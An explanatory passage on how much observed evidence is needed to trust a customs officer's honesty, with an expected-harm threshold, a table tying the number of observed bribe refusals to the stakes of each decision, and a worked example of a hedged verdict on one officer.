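Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a professional standard for psychological tests under which a test's validity depends on how people plan to use its scores. The same evidence could be good enough for one decision and too weak for another.

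Let *p* be the probability that X is honest, *T* the harm of trusting a dishonest officer and *D* the harm of distrusting an honest one. Trusting X has an expected harm of $(1-p)T$, and distrusting X has an expected harm of $pD$. Trusting X is therefore the better choice when:

$$p > \frac{T}{T + D}$$

The last column below assumes the same mix of officers as before, with nobody watching.

| What the verdict decides | *T* compared with *D* | Probability needed | Refusals needed |
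|---|---|---|---|
| Who teaches new officers to recognise bribes | Equal | 50% | 7 |
| Who keeps the keys to the confiscated goods | 9 times as great | 90% | 14 |
| Who issues permits alone at night | 99 times as great | 99% | 21 |

These numbers are too low if some corrupt officers are cautious, because refusals at the counter can't separate them from honest officers. With the earlier figures for bribes that seem undetectable, two refusals would be enough for the keys and three for the night shift, provided X suspected nothing.

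When X could lose a job over the verdict, condemning an honest officer may be the more serious mistake. The observer then needs strong evidence that X is dishonest, and a lack of proof that X is honest isn't enough. A record can easily be too weak to justify either promoting or dismissing X.

People may also use a verdict for decisions the observer never intended it to inform. Sun and Schwitzgebel report that Robert Hare, who created a widely used checklist for psychopathy, worried about its misuse in decisions such as whether to parole prisoners. If officers learn that promotion depends on refusing bribes at the counter, they also have a reason to refuse them there and take them elsewhere.

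### A verdict on X

Suppose the observer has now tested X for six months, well beyond the original twenty refusals. A reasonable verdict might read:

> From March to August, X refused all 300 bribes travellers offered at the counter, worth between $5 and $5,000, while other officers accepted about one in ten similar offers. X also filed accurate overtime claims in all 20 weeks we checked at random, and corrected 19 of 20 false log entries, leaving one that kept a detained boy with his mother. X refused 40 of the bribes when there was no bonus and X apparently believed nobody would find out, so fear, reward and reputation are unlikely to explain the record. X may accept bribes above $5,000, or may refuse out of pride or habit, and we have not seen whether X admits mistakes that could lead to punishment. We conclude that X was reliably honest about money at this post during these months, but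 not that X is just.

This would be enough to let X teach new officers about bribes, and probably to give X the keys to the confiscated goods. But it would not justify letting X issue permits alone at night if smugglers pay $100,000 for one, because nobody has seen how X responds to an offer that large.
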